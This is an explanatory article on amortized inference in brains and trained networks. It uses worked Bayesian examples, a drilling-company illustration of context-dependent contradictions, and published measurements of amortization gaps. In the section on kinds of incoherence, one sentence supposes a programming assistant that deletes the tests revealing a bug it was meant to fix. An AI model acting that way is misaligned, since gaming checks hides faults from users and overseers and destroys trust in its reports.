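# Amortized inference and cached heuristics in brains and trained neural networks

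## What amortized inference is

Amortized inference means answering a question with a mapping learned from earlier questions, so that most of the computing happens during learning and very little when the question arrives. The name comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over time. Machine-learning researchers use the method to fit statistical models to large datasets. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the idea to explain how people and animals reach fast judgments with slow and limited brains. The opposite is memoryless inference, which works out each answer from scratch.

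A learned mapping saves computation, but it fits the questions that came up most often during learning and may fit others badly. It can then produce incompatible answers to two wordings of the same question. Judging how bad this is requires knowing the right answer, and for uncertain matters the usual standard is a rule from probability theory.

### Bayes' rule and what it costs

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis once some evidence has come in. It takes two ingredients. The prior, $P(h)$, is the probability of hypothesis $h$ before the evidence. The likelihood, $P(d\mid h)$, is the probability of seeing the data $d$ if $h$ were true. The result, $P(h\mid d)$, is the posterior:

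$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(d\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Dasgupta's Harvard doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* (2019), explains the rule with a coin that may be fair, biased toward heads or biased toward tails. Suppose most coins are fair, biased coins land on their favored side 90% of the time, and someone flips a coin twice and gets heads both times.

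| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of two heads | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| Biased toward heads | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.081 | 0.29 |
| Biased toward tails | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

The products add up to 0.282, and dividing each product by that sum gives the posterior. Two heads have nearly tripled the probability that the coin is biased towards heads, but a fair coin is still the best guess. We can also use the posterior to predict the next flip. The chance of heads is the average of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, weighted by their posterior probabilities, which comes to 0.61.

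The sum in the denominator is hard to compute because it runs over every hypothesis. Three hypotheses are easy to sum over, but a patient may have any combination of $N$ conditions, which makes $2^N$ hypotheses, or more than a billion for thirty conditions. Vision can involve far more. If the visual system has to assign each of $N$ locations in an image to one of $K$ objects, there are $K^N$ ways to do it, which is $10^{100}$ for ten objects and a hundred locations. Some pairs of prior and likelihood have a shortcut formula for the sum, but Dasgupta notes that many real processes do not fit them.

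Two kinds of approximation avoid the full sum. Monte Carlo methods draw hypotheses at random, so that more probable ones turn up more often, and count how often each appears. Variational methods choose a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and search it for the member closest to the posterior. Both can take many steps to answer one question, and their standard forms start over for the next one.

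### Answering from scratch and answering from memory

A query is a question together with its evidence, and the query distribution is how often each kind of query turns up in a system's experience or training. A memoryless method ignores the query distribution. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014), the paper that brought the subject into psychology, acknowledges one advantage of this design, which is that inferences cannot interfere with each other. It also points out that the design is wasteful, because answering the same query twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones.

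A well-known picture of a dalmatian illustrates amortized inference. Most people find the dog extremely hard to make out at first. Once they have found it, they recognize it instantly every time they look again, so the visual system must be reusing the result of the first long search rather than repeating it.

The picture alone shows little more than that people remember answers. Queries that resemble an old one without matching it are harder and more common. Even someone viewing a single image constantly moves their head and eyes, and each movement changes the evidence slightly, so a stored answer may need adjusting. Gershman and Goodman use "amortized inference" for this wider problem of reusing old inferences flexibly across related queries.

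Reuse helps only when queries resemble each other. Dasgupta argues that if a query is rare, there may be too little past work to draw on, and storing an answer nobody will need again can use more resources than it saves.

### Three ways to reuse earlier work

The simplest method is to store the whole answer and look it up when the same query recurs. Computer scientists call this memoization. The stored answer is as good as it was the first time, but it is useless for any other query.

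A system can also store part of an answer and combine it with other parts. A kitchen example comes from a short summary of the thesis, Dasgupta, in *Précis for Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*. Someone who has seen a sink in a room judges how probable a microwave is, and then how probable a toaster is given both the sink and a microwave. A third question, about the probability of finding both appliances, now needs only a multiplication:

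$$P(\text{toaster and microwave}\mid\text{sink})=P(\text{toaster}\mid\text{sink, microwave})\times P(\text{microwave}\mid\text{sink})$$

With 0.5 and 0.6 on the right-hand side, the answer is 0.3. If the person had estimated 0.8 for the microwave, the answer would have been 0.4. Errors in stored inferences carry over into the answers that reuse them, and Gershman and Goodman's experiments looked for this effect in people. Another question is which inferences to store. Storing a complex inference saves more computation but takes more memory, and it is redundant if simpler stored inferences can be combined to produce the same result.

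A cruder kind of composition stores a best guess and discards the uncertainty about it. *Representations of uncertainty* (Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel, 2021), a review of how brains might handle uncertainty, describes amortization as treating a hidden quantity as if it had been observed, using the value inferred earlier. In the coin example, the system would settle on "fair" after two heads and give the next flip a 0.50 probability of heads, whereas the full posterior gives 0.61.

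The most powerful form of reuse is to learn a mapping that generalizes. After solving many inference problems, a system has a collection of queries paired with answers, and it can fit a function to those pairs, as in regression. This function is called a recognition model, or in some machine-learning papers an inference network or encoder. It responds immediately, even to queries the system has never seen. Dasgupta and Gershman (2021), in *Memory as a Computational Resource*, call this kind of amortization "a distributed form of memoization", since no single entry in memory holds any particular answer.

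The difference from memoryless inference is easy to write down. Let $Q_\phi$ be an approximate posterior with adjustable settings $\phi$, and let $D_{KL}$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is zero only when they agree. A memoryless variational method solves a new problem for every query $d$:

$$\phi^*(d)=\arg\min_{\phi}\;D_{KL}\big[Q_{\phi}(h)\,\|\,P(h\mid d)\big]$$

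An amortized method trains one function $f_w$, which turns any query into settings, and chooses its parameters $w$ to do well on average:

$$w^*=\arg\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}_{d\,\sim\,\text{query distribution}}\,D_{KL}\big[Q_{f_w(d)}(h)\,\|\,P(h\mid d)\big]$$

Frequent queries dominate that average and rare ones barely count, so a function of limited flexibility will be most accurate on the frequent ones. The extra error from sharing one mapping among all queries is called the amortization gap. In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) tried to close this gap by letting the network refine its answers over several steps.

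There is an apparent circularity here, since measuring the mismatch seems to require the very posterior that nobody can afford to compute. Variational methods get around it with the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

$$\text{ELBO}=\sum_h Q(h)\log\frac{P(d\mid h)P(h)}{Q(h)}=\log P(d)-D_{KL}\big[Q(h)\,\|\,P(h\mid d)\big]$$

The middle expression uses only the prior and the likelihood, which take little compute to evaluate. Because $\log P(d)$ does not depend on $Q$, raising the bound lowers the mismatch by the same amount. A network can therefore learn to approximate posteriors without being trained on correct ones.

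Amortized inference can also be combined with memoryless inference. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) trained fast mappings that run a probabilistic model backwards, from observations to likely causes, and used them to propose moves to a Monte Carlo sampler. The sampler accepts or rejects each proposal by a rule that corrects for the mapping's mistakes. On a network of 120 interlinked variables, they trained on ten inference tasks and tested on another. With little training, proposals that changed up to twenty variables at once did worse than a standard sampler, because the rule rejected most of them. With more training samples, these large proposals reached accurate answers sooner. A learned mapping can therefore supply a first guess for slower computation to correct, provided that something checks the guess.

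How much to amortize is a separate choice. Koblinger and colleagues imagine a commuter looking for a bicycle at a crowded station. She could infer where the bicycle probably is and then decide which way to turn, or she could use a direct mapping from what she sees to a turn. The direct mapping takes less computation. But if a parked car blocks the way to the right, she has to learn a new mapping, whereas if she had inferred where the bicycle is, she would only have to reconsider the turn.

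### A short history

Memoization is the oldest of these ideas; Gershman and Goodman trace the term to a 1968 paper by Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence. Dayan, Hinton and colleagues (1995), in *The Helmholtz Machine*, studied models in which each pattern could arise in exponentially many ways. They trained a bottom-up recognition network alongside the top-down model by maximizing a lower bound, and suggested that the two directions might correspond to pathways in the cortex. Stuhlmüller and colleagues used the phrase "amortized inference" in 2013, observing that people recognize words and scenes within a few hundred milliseconds, which barely leaves time for a single pass from evidence to interpretation. The same winter, Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced the variational autoencoder in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. They trained a neural network to output an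 approximate posterior for each data point, which avoided a computationally demanding iterative procedure for each one. Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, independently developed nearly the same method. They called it "amortised inference" and cited Gershman and Goodman, so the machine-learning usage came partly from psychology. The idea has since spread well beyond probability puzzles. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, list amortized inference among the ways humans cope with the slowness of reasoning when they think about causes.

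### When a network's forward pass counts as amortized inference

A forward pass is one run of a trained network from input to output. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder's forward pass is amortized inference in the full sense, because the designers specify a prior and a likelihood, which together determine a posterior, and training pushes the encoder's output toward that posterior. Even then, generalization is not automatic. Rezende and colleagues had to add noise to their recognition model during training, because without it the model gave inaccurate answers for data points it had not been trained on.

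An image classifier is a less direct example of amortized inference. It learns from labeled examples, without an explicit model of how cats and dogs give rise to pictures. Dasgupta still counts it as amortized because its output approximates a posterior over labels, and a single pass replaces the work of computing that posterior from a full model. But the classifier learns about the world and learns how to infer at the same time, so if it makes a mistake, it may be hard to tell whether it lacked information or used a poor shortcut.

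For language models, the comparison with amortized inference is an analogy. In *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018) distinguish an inference network, which outputs the parameters of an approximate posterior over hidden variables, from a plain language model, which is defined without hidden variables and assigns a probability to each next word given the words before it. Their example of a plain language model is a recurrent network. Today's models use a different architecture but still learn to predict text piece by piece.

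Suppose a network is trained only to predict the next flip, using many records of coins drawn from the mix in the table. If it learns well, its output after two heads will be close to 0.61, the Bayesian prediction, even though its designers never mentioned three kinds of coin. Text also has hidden causes, such as the writer's topic and purpose, and picking up on them helps a network predict text. But no one has stated a prior over those causes, or a likelihood, so there is no agreed posterior to score the network against. Later training on human ratings or correct solutions also changes what the network is trained to produce.

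In language models too, computing done in advance reduces the computing needed for each answer, and accuracy depends on the query distribution. A direct response, meaning an answer without written reasoning first, draws on computing already done in training and should be better on familiar kinds of question. Researchers have no exact standard for measuring a language model's error, so they have to pick tasks where they know the right answer by other means, or look for answers that contradict each other.

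### Four meanings of "incoherent"

"Incoherent" can refer to at least four faults, and a system can have one without the others.

A set of probabilities is incoherent if it breaks the rules of probability. In a standard case described in Dasgupta's summary, people hear that a room contains a table and estimate the chance that it also contains an object beginning with C. They give a higher estimate if the question mentions a chair, a curtain or a computer "or any other object" beginning with C, and a lower one if it mentions a canoe or a cow. The event is the same in every version, so it can have only one probability.

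Preferences are incoherent if they shift with irrelevant context. For example, a shopper might prefer the cheaper of two cameras, then switch to the more expensive one when the shop adds a third that she doesn't want. Context-bound inconsistency is the general term for giving incompatible answers or making incompatible choices on the same question when irrelevant context changes. It covers both the shopper and the example of objects beginning with C. But a forecaster who assigns a probability of 0.6 to both rain and no rain at the same time breaks the rules of probability without any change of context.

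A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt, because it usually picks its words partly at random. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from this variation rather than from a consistent mistake. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores zero. The measure doesn't detect context-bound inconsistency, since a model with no randomness always gives the same answer to the same wording but may still contradict itself between wordings. Variation also doesn't imply that a model's probabilities are wrong. A system that computed the correct posterior over coin types and sampled its answer from it would answer "fair" about 71 times in 100 and something else the rest of the time.

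Finally, an agent may fail to pursue one goal over time, like a programming assistant that starts out fixing a bug and hours later deletes the tests that reveal it. This kind of failure matters most in arguments about whether AI systems have stable aims, and amortization alone does not cause it. For example, chess programs can consult endgame tables, which store the outcome of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. A program that takes its moves from such a table does almost no searching during the game, yet it always wins from a winning position.

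## Why a limited learned mapping contradicts itself from one context to another

An endgame table stores a separate entry for every position it covers, so no entry has to be a compromise between positions. A recognition model usually has far fewer parameters than there are possible queries, so many queries have to share them. Training therefore produces a compromise that suits the queries in the training data, and a different mix of queries produces a different compromise. A system that has learned a separate compromise for each of two settings can answer the same question differently depending on the setting.

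### Two sources of error

To compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an approximate answer $Q$ and the true posterior $P$, start with the ratio of the two probabilities for each hypothesis, $Q$ over $P$, and take its logarithm. Then average these logarithms, weighting each one by $Q$:

$$D_{KL}[Q\,\|\,P]=\sum_h Q(h)\,\log\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}$$

Suppose the true posterior gives two hypotheses 50% each, while a mapping gives them 12% and 88%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is $0.12\ln(0.12/0.5)+0.88\ln(0.88/0.5)$, or about 0.33 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

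Swapping $Q$ and $P$ gives 0.43 nats, so the order matters. With $Q$ first, as in the variational methods described earlier, the penalty for ignoring a real possibility is limited. In this case, the penalty for an answer of 100% and 0% would be 0.69 nats. With $P$ first, the penalty for the same answer would be infinite, because that answer rules out something that may be true.

A mapping can miss the posterior because the permitted form of answer is too simple, as when a single bell curve has to stand in for a posterior with two peaks. It can also miss because it picks the wrong answer of the permitted form. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separated these errors. Write $Q_{f(d)}$ for the mapping's answer to query $d$, and $Q^*_d$ for the permitted answer closest to the posterior. Then:

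$$\underbrace{D_{KL}[Q_{f(d)}\|P]}_{\text{inference gap}}=\underbrace{D_{KL}[Q^*_d\|P]}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{D_{KL}[Q_{f(d)}\|P]-D_{KL}[Q^*_d\|P]}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

Neither term on the right can be negative, since no permitted answer beats $Q^*_d$. The amortization gap can be measured without the exact posterior, because it equals the ELBO of the best permitted answer minus the ELBO of the mapping's answer. Cremer and colleagues found the best permitted answer by optimizing afresh for each image. Their plots for handwritten digits show both kinds of failure. One digit had a two-peaked posterior that no single bell curve could match. For another, the mapping put its bell curve almost entirely in the wrong place.

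In *Amortized Variational Inference*, Margossian and Blei (2023) show that the amortization gap can be closed completely only if the mapping is flexible enough and its inputs determine the best answer. If two queries give the mapping the same input but have different best answers, it can't get both right. One of their examples is a time series in which each hidden quantity depends on both the current and the previous observation. However large the mapping is, it can close the gap only if it takes both observations as input. For hidden Markov models, in which each hidden state depends on the state before it, they show that the gap generally remains even if the mapping takes in additional observations. In one simple linear model, by contrast, three parameters are enough to close the gap for any number of observations.

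### Why rare queries come off worst

Because training minimizes average error, a rare query has little influence on the mapping. If a query makes up one in a thousand training examples and has an error of 5 nats, it adds only 0.005 nats to the average. Reducing the error on each of the other examples by about 0.005 nats would offset it.

When queries share parameters, a change that improves a rare answer may make common answers worse, and the common ones count for more. This weighting would do no harm if each query had its own parameters, since the system could then improve a rare answer without changing the common ones. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) argue in *A theory of learning to infer* that the brain's recognition model also trades accuracy on rare queries for accuracy on common ones, because its resources are limited.

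### One question in two domains

A small example shows how this turns into contradiction. It uses log-odds, which are the logarithm of a hypothesis's probability divided by the probability of the alternative. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, −2 means 12% and +2 means 88%. In these units Bayes' rule is an addition, because the expensive denominator cancels:

$$\log\frac{P(h\mid d)}{P(\text{not }h\mid d)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{P(h)}{P(\text{not }h)}}_{p}+\underbrace{\log\frac{P(d\mid h)}{P(d\mid\text{not }h)}}_{e}$$

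Suppose an oil company wants to know whether a site holds oil. The prior $p$ comes from the region's drilling record, and the evidence $e$ comes from a seismic survey. The right answer is always $p+e$, but the company's mapping only has the capacity to use one of the two numbers.

Office A handles sites from very different regions and uses cheap, weak surveys, while Office B handles sites from similar regions and uses detailed ones. In both offices $p$ and $e$ average zero and vary independently. A mapping that uses only $p$ minimizes its mean squared error by outputting $p$, because $e$ averages zero whatever the value of $p$. That error equals the variance of $e$. Likewise, the lowest mean squared error for a mapping that uses only $e$ equals the variance of $p$. Training therefore produces a mapping that uses whichever input varies more.

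| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the prior, $p$ | 2 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the evidence, $e$ | 0.5 | 2 |
| Mean squared error from reading only $p$ | 0.25 | 4 |
| Mean squared error from reading only $e$ | 4 | 0.25 |
| Input that the trained mapping reads | $p$ | $e$ |
| Answer when $p=-2$ and $e=+2$ | 12% | 88% |

Each mapping accounts for 94% of the variation in the right answer on its own office's sites. But at a site with a poor regional record and a very encouraging survey, with $p=-2$ and $e=+2$, the two cancel and the right answer is 50%. Office A's mapping returns 12% and office B's returns 88%. If the inputs follow bell curves, office A sees a survey this far from average, in either direction, at about one in 16,000 sites, and office B sees a regional record this unusual equally rarely. The squared error on this site is 4 in both offices, sixteen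 times the average.

One system serving both offices could learn both habits if each query identified the office that sent it, for example by its letterhead. Changing only the letterhead would then move the answer from 12% to 88%, even though $p$ and $e$ already contain all the relevant information about whether there is oil. This is an example of context-bound inconsistency. Dasgupta and colleagues give a similar explanation for why people neglect prior probabilities in some experiments and new evidence in others.

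### Buying at one price and selling at another

If the company acts on these probabilities, it can lose money no matter what is underground. Suppose a contract pays $100 if the site holds oil. Office A values the contract at $12, so it will sell one for $13. Office B values it at $88, so it will buy one for $87. A trader buys from office A, sells to office B and keeps $74. The company now holds its own contract, so any payout only moves money between its offices, and it has lost $74 whether or not the site holds oil.

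Philosophers call a set of trades with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. The trader here doesn't need to know any geology and only has to notice the two prices. The loss depends on whether someone can ask the same question in both contexts and whether the company fails to compare the answers. If no site ever reached both offices, the inconsistency would still exist, but no one could exploit it this way.

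### Adding capacity

A larger mapping that computes $w_p\,p+w_e\,e$, with both weights free, can remove the contradiction. If the training answers are accurate, either office's records lead to weights of 1 and 1, because any other weights leave some error. The site with $p=-2$ and $e=+2$ then gets 50% under either letterhead, so the trader has nothing to exploit.

Noisy training answers slow this down. In office A the survey varies a quarter as much as the prior, so learning $w_e$ as precisely as $w_p$ takes sixteen times as many examples.

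If an input never varies, no number of examples can determine its weight. Suppose every survey in office A's records was inconclusive, with $e=0$. The weight $w_e$ then multiplies zero in every example, so every value fits the records equally well. When the first strong survey arrives, with $p=-2$ and $e=+2$, a weight of 0 gives 12%, a weight of 1 gives 50% and a weight of 2 gives 88%. The answer depends on the weight's starting value or some detail of the training method. Adding parameters would not make the records determine the answer.

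The original mapping had too little capacity to represent a relationship in its training data, a problem that more parameters can fix. The enlarged mapping lacks coverage because its training data never contained the relationship. Fixing this requires different training data or some knowledge built in from outside.

*Amortized Inference for Sampling Distributions Where the Bootstrap Fails* (2026) describes a network that learned to ignore its input. The network was meant to predict from a dataset how a statistic would vary across repeated samples. In an early version of the project, all training examples from the same random process shared one target, so the best strategy was to memorize the target and ignore the data. The network's accuracy looked excellent, but a five-minute check showed that its predictions stayed the same when noise or zeros replaced the input. A larger network would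 have learned the same thing. Drawing new parameters for every example fixed the problem, because the right output then depended on the data.

Designers can also build the addition into the network. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) introduces networks that take the observations and descriptions of the prior and the likelihood as inputs. The network turns each input into a numerical contribution, adds the contributions and converts the total into a posterior, much as $p$ and $e$ add up in the drilling example. One trained network can therefore handle many combinations of priors and likelihoods, but the distribution types chosen for its training still limit what it can do.

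A similar distinction appears in work on prior-data fitted networks, which train on large numbers of synthetic datasets and then make a Bayesian prediction for a new dataset in a single forward pass. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, break down the error of such a network on real tasks:

$$\text{error}=\text{coverage}+\lambda\,(\text{amortization}+\text{context}+\text{transport})+(1-\lambda)\,\text{off-support}$$

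Here $\lambda$ is the share of real tasks that the synthetic training could have produced. The terms are:

- **Coverage:** the cost of real tasks that the synthetic training could not have produced, whatever network is used.
- **Amortization:** the network's distance from the exact Bayesian prediction on the kind of tasks it trained on.
- **Context:** the error that even exact Bayesian inference makes, because each dataset is finite.
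- **Transport:** the change in error when real tasks come in different proportions from the training tasks. It is positive when the network's weak spots come up more often.
- **Off-support:** the network's own error on tasks outside its training, compared with the closest task that training could have produced.

Training controls only the amortization term. If the oil company moved office A's one-input mapping to office B, the resulting error would resemble transport error, because every combination of inputs in office B was also possible in office A, but in different proportions. The mean squared error would rise from 0.25 to 4. Errors on strong surveys that never occurred in training would count as coverage and off-support error.

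Hülskamp and colleagues also trained several networks independently and compared their predictions on real datasets. Increasing the size from 1.5 million to 9 million parameters only reduced how often two networks chose different answers from 7.5% to 5.9%. Extra training data also did little after a certain point. The researchers think the remaining disagreement falls mostly on inputs that are rare in training, where errors barely affect the training objective. This fits the account above, although they could not compute the exact answers for these datasets.

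Extra capacity can even make inference worse. Cremer and colleagues found that a larger encoder overfitted its training images and, on new images, gave worse approximate posteriors than a smaller encoder with a more flexible family of distributions.

### Reasoning from a cached answer

The other remedy is test-time reasoning, which is extra computation a trained system does on a query before answering. Suppose the system starts from its cached answer, and each reasoning step halves the remaining error in log-odds. For the site with $p=-2$ and $e=+2$, the log-odds in office A go from −2 to −1, −0.5 and −0.25, approaching the correct value of 0. Office B's answer approaches 0 from above.

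| Reasoning steps | Office A | Office B | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 88% | 76 |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 46 |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | 24 |
| 3 | 44% | 56% | 12 |

Three steps remove most of the contradiction, but the answers still depend partly on the starting point. The difference falls below one percentage point only after seven steps. A system that can do only limited reasoning would therefore remain somewhat inconsistent across contexts, especially on questions where each step corrects less.

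These steps work because each one uses both $p$ and $e$, so the correction can depend on how far the current answer is from their sum. Importance weighting is a general statistical method for making such corrections. It draws possible answers from the cached guess and weights each draw by its prior times its likelihood, divided by its probability under the guess. From office A's guess of 12%, 100 draws might give 12 "oil" and 88 "dry". Each "oil" draw gets about 7.4 times the weight of a "dry" draw, because the survey favors oil by that factor and the guess did not include the survey. The weighted totals are about 89 for oil and 88 for dry, so the corrected probability of oil is very nearly 50%. Starting from office B's guess of 88% gives the same answer, with the larger weight on the "dry" draws.

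Rohleff and Schropp (2026), in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, used this kind of correction in models that help set drug doses. A neural network estimates each patient's parameters, and the algorithm draws samples around that estimate and reweights them using the full model. They proved that the estimates for the whole population converge to points where small changes no longer improve the likelihood, however well the network has been trained. A poor estimate for a patient may still take many samples to correct. To stop a few samples from dominating the total, they draw from a distribution with heavier tails than the posterior.

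Reasoning has no such guarantee if every step uses the same faulty mapping. Office A's mapping takes only $p$ as input, so if the system consults it again to check its answer of −2 log-odds, it gets −2 again. The apparent error is zero, and the answer stays at 12% after any number of steps. If the system treats each consultation as new evidence, the log-odds go from −2 to −4 to −6 and the probability drops from 12% to 2% to 0.2%, moving further from the right answer of 50%.

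A faulty mapping can still contribute to a good answer if different steps use it to answer different questions. The system serving both offices correctly returns the prior under office A's letterhead and the evidence under office B's. A procedure that collected both numbers and added them would reach 50%. But neither habit includes the rule that the numbers should be added, so the system would have to get that rule elsewhere.

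### Errors without contradictions

A contradiction always implies an error, because if two answers to the same question are 76 points apart, at least one must be off by 38 points or more. But an amortization gap can exist without a contradiction. For example, a site might have a good regional record and an encouraging survey, with $p=+2$ and $e=+2$. The right answer is 98%. Office A reads $p$ and office B reads $e$, and both return 88%, so comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

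Hülskamp and colleagues extend this point to any number of networks with an identity from information theory. When several networks answer one query, their average error equals the error of their averaged answer plus a disagreement term, $\Delta$. Error here means the divergence with $P$ first, and $\Delta$ is zero if the networks agree and positive if they don't. Researchers can estimate $\Delta$ without knowing the exact posterior, but comparing networks gives no information about the error of the averaged answer, which is the error they share. For the site with $p=-2$ and $e=+2$, each office's error is 0.43 nats. Their average answer is 50%, and averaging removes all of the error because it all comes from disagreement. If both offices had learned to read $p$, both would return 12%, so they would not disagree and averaging would leave the error at 0.43 nats.

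A single mapping can also be coherent but inaccurate. Suppose the company removes the letterhead and trains one mapping on an equal mix of both offices' sites, and the mapping can again use only one number. Whichever number it uses, its mean squared error is $(0.25+4)/2$, or about 2.1. The system that switches between habits has a mean squared error of 0.25, so training for average accuracy alone would favor it even though it contradicts itself. The unified mapping gives each site the same answer in both offices, which removes the trader's guaranteed profit, although someone who knew the geology could still expect to profit from its mistakes.

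Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, constrained the mapping more gently by adding noise to the encoder's input during training, which pushes it to give similar answers to similar inputs. They showed that the best encoder then gives each input a blend of the answers that suit nearby training examples. Moderate noise improved their models' fit to new images. As the noise increases, the blend includes more distant examples, until every input gets the same answer and the mapping never contradicts itself but carries no information about the input.

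## Measured gaps in networks whose exact answer is known

The drilling company's errors were easy to measure because the right answer was always $p+e$. Researchers can build neural networks that are almost as easy to check. They choose the process that generates the data, so they know the right answer to each query, or they use a lot of computation to get very close to it for a few queries. They can change one part of the network at a time and see which change reduces the error.

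### The first measurements

Cremer and colleagues measured both the approximation gap and the amortization gap in variational autoencoders trained on small images. They calculated the amortization gap as the difference between the two ELBOs described earlier. For the approximation gap, they subtracted the ELBO of the best permitted answer from the log probability that the model assigns to each image.

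No formula gives this log probability, so they estimated it with two computationally intensive sampling methods that tend to underestimate it, and kept the higher estimate. One method moved 100 chains of samples from the prior to the posterior through 10,000 intermediate distributions. On simulated images, where they could also compute an upper bound, the lower and upper bounds differed by less than 0.1 nats for digits and clothing and by less than 1 nat for photographs. Finding the best permitted answer by optimizing separately for each image was so slow that they used only 1,000 images of digits, 1,000 of clothing and 100 photographs.

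The table gives their results on training images, in nats, for encoders that answer with a simple bell curve.

| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Amortization gap with a larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 | 3.09 |
| Simplified color photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 | not tested |

For photographs, the amortization gap, which comes from sharing one mapping, was about two and a half times the approximation gap, which comes from restricting answers to bell curves. With a more flexible family of answers, the approximation gap fell to 1.60 nats, but the amortization gap was 42.12 nats. Enlarging the encoder from 200 to 500 units per hidden layer reduced the amortization gap by 17% for digits and 27% for clothing, so limited capacity was part of the problem, but most of the gap remained.

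Much weaker encoders did far worse. Cremer and colleagues froze a trained digit decoder, which fixed the exact posteriors, and trained new encoders with no hidden layers. The amortization gap was 43 nats when the encoder's answers were bell curves and 13 nats when they could take more flexible shapes. The parameters that added this flexibility also made the mapping from input to answer more powerful, which suggests that some improvements credited to flexible answers came from better amortization.

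The small approximation gaps also call for some caution. A variational autoencoder trains its decoder alongside its encoder, and the decoder can learn a model whose posteriors bell curves fit well. The approximation gap on digits fell from 3.90 to 1.63 nats when the decoder went from no hidden layers to four. Approximation gaps could be larger when something outside the network fixes the posterior, because training can't adjust it in this way.

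### Larger encoders and new images

All of these figures come from images used in training. On new images the larger encoder overfitted, as the previous section described. Shu and colleagues argued in 2018 that encoders in general risk overfitting, and that limiting the encoder can improve both its inferences and the model trained with it. They tried adding noise to the encoder's input and capping the size of its weights, without changing the decoder's architecture.

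With an equal mix of noisy and clean inputs, the total inference gap on new images fell from 8.5 to 6.3 nats for digits and from 28.9 to 23.4 for silhouettes of objects. For characters from many alphabets, it rose slightly, from 12.0 to 12.6, although the model's fit to new images improved there too. Shu and colleagues chose small datasets on which overfitting was likely, and they limited how sharply the encoder's outputs could change, not how many parameters it had. Their results therefore don't conflict with the table above. Extra capacity helps an encoder fit its training queries, but when there are few of them, some of what it fits is specific to those queries.

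### Combinations missing from training

More training data prevents overfitting only if it covers later queries. A study of sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for concepts inside language models, tested what happens when it doesn't. The method treats each internal state as a sum of a few concept directions from a large set. A trained encoder estimates in one pass which concepts are present and how strongly. The slower alternative is to search separately for the concepts in each state.

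*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test that compresses three concepts, with at most two present at once, into two dimensions. If the concepts are arrows of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart, then a point that is 0.6 of arrow 1 plus 0.4 of arrow 3 is also 0.2 of arrow 1 minus 0.4 of arrow 2. But a concept can't be present in a negative amount, which rules out the second description, as well as any that uses only arrows 2 and 3, since both amounts would be negative. Only the first description is allowed, so a search that knows the arrows will find it.

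The training data paired concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never concept 1 with concept 3. An encoder enlarged with an extra layer of 256 units recovered the familiar pairs almost perfectly. Because of the same coverage problem as in the drilling example, it got every point from the unseen pair wrong, assigning them all to pairs from the training data.

In their larger simulations, however, most of the error came from the learned dictionary rather than from amortized inference. The dictionary is the set of concept directions that a sparse autoencoder learns along with its encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the learned dictionary and replaced the encoder with a separate search for each query. For most types of sparse autoencoder, the correlation between recovered and true concepts stayed at roughly 0.15 to 0.4, because most of the learned directions were wrong.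 A classical method that learned its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95, though its correlation dropped to about 0.3 with 10,000 concepts. A search using the true dictionary was nearly perfect.

### Information lost before the answer

A network can also fail on familiar queries if an early step discards information the answer depends on. In *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes*, Young (2026) studied this in a case with exact formulas. A Gaussian process predicts a curve from scattered measurements and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The exact calculation takes about a thousand times as much work for ten times as many measurements. A neural process is a trained network that approximates this calculation. It turns each measurement into a list of numbers, called features, averages the lists, and predicts from the average, so its work grows only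 in proportion to the number of measurements.

The averaging can make different queries look identical. Suppose measurements are taken at locations between 0 and 1, and the only feature is the cosine of $\pi$ times the location. The feature values are +0.95 and −0.95 at locations 0.10 and 0.90, and +0.16 and −0.16 at locations 0.45 and 0.55, so both pairs average to zero. But the wide pair gives more information about the curve. In Young's example the correct posterior variance is 0.30 for the wide pair and 0.94 for the close pair. The network has to give both pairs the same variance, however large the rest of it is.

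Young's remedy is to also average the products of features. In this example the products are squares, which average 0.90 and 0.02, so the network can tell the pairs apart. In tests with three features, this change made the amortization gap 5 times smaller with 50 measurements and 50 times smaller with 500. With eight features and 50 measurements, the two kinds of averaging did equally well, because the curves were smooth and the additional features mattered little.

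Another error in the same networks resembles context-bound inconsistency. In a Gaussian process with known settings, uncertainty depends on where the measurements were taken but not on the values measured. A neural process combines locations and values in one summary, so its uncertainty estimate can change when only the values do. Young kept the locations fixed, drew new values and recorded how much the network's variance estimate changed. The part of this variation due to measurement noise fell from 0.015 to 0.0008 as the number of measurements rose from 5 to 1,000, while the part due to the curve itself stayed at about 0.21.

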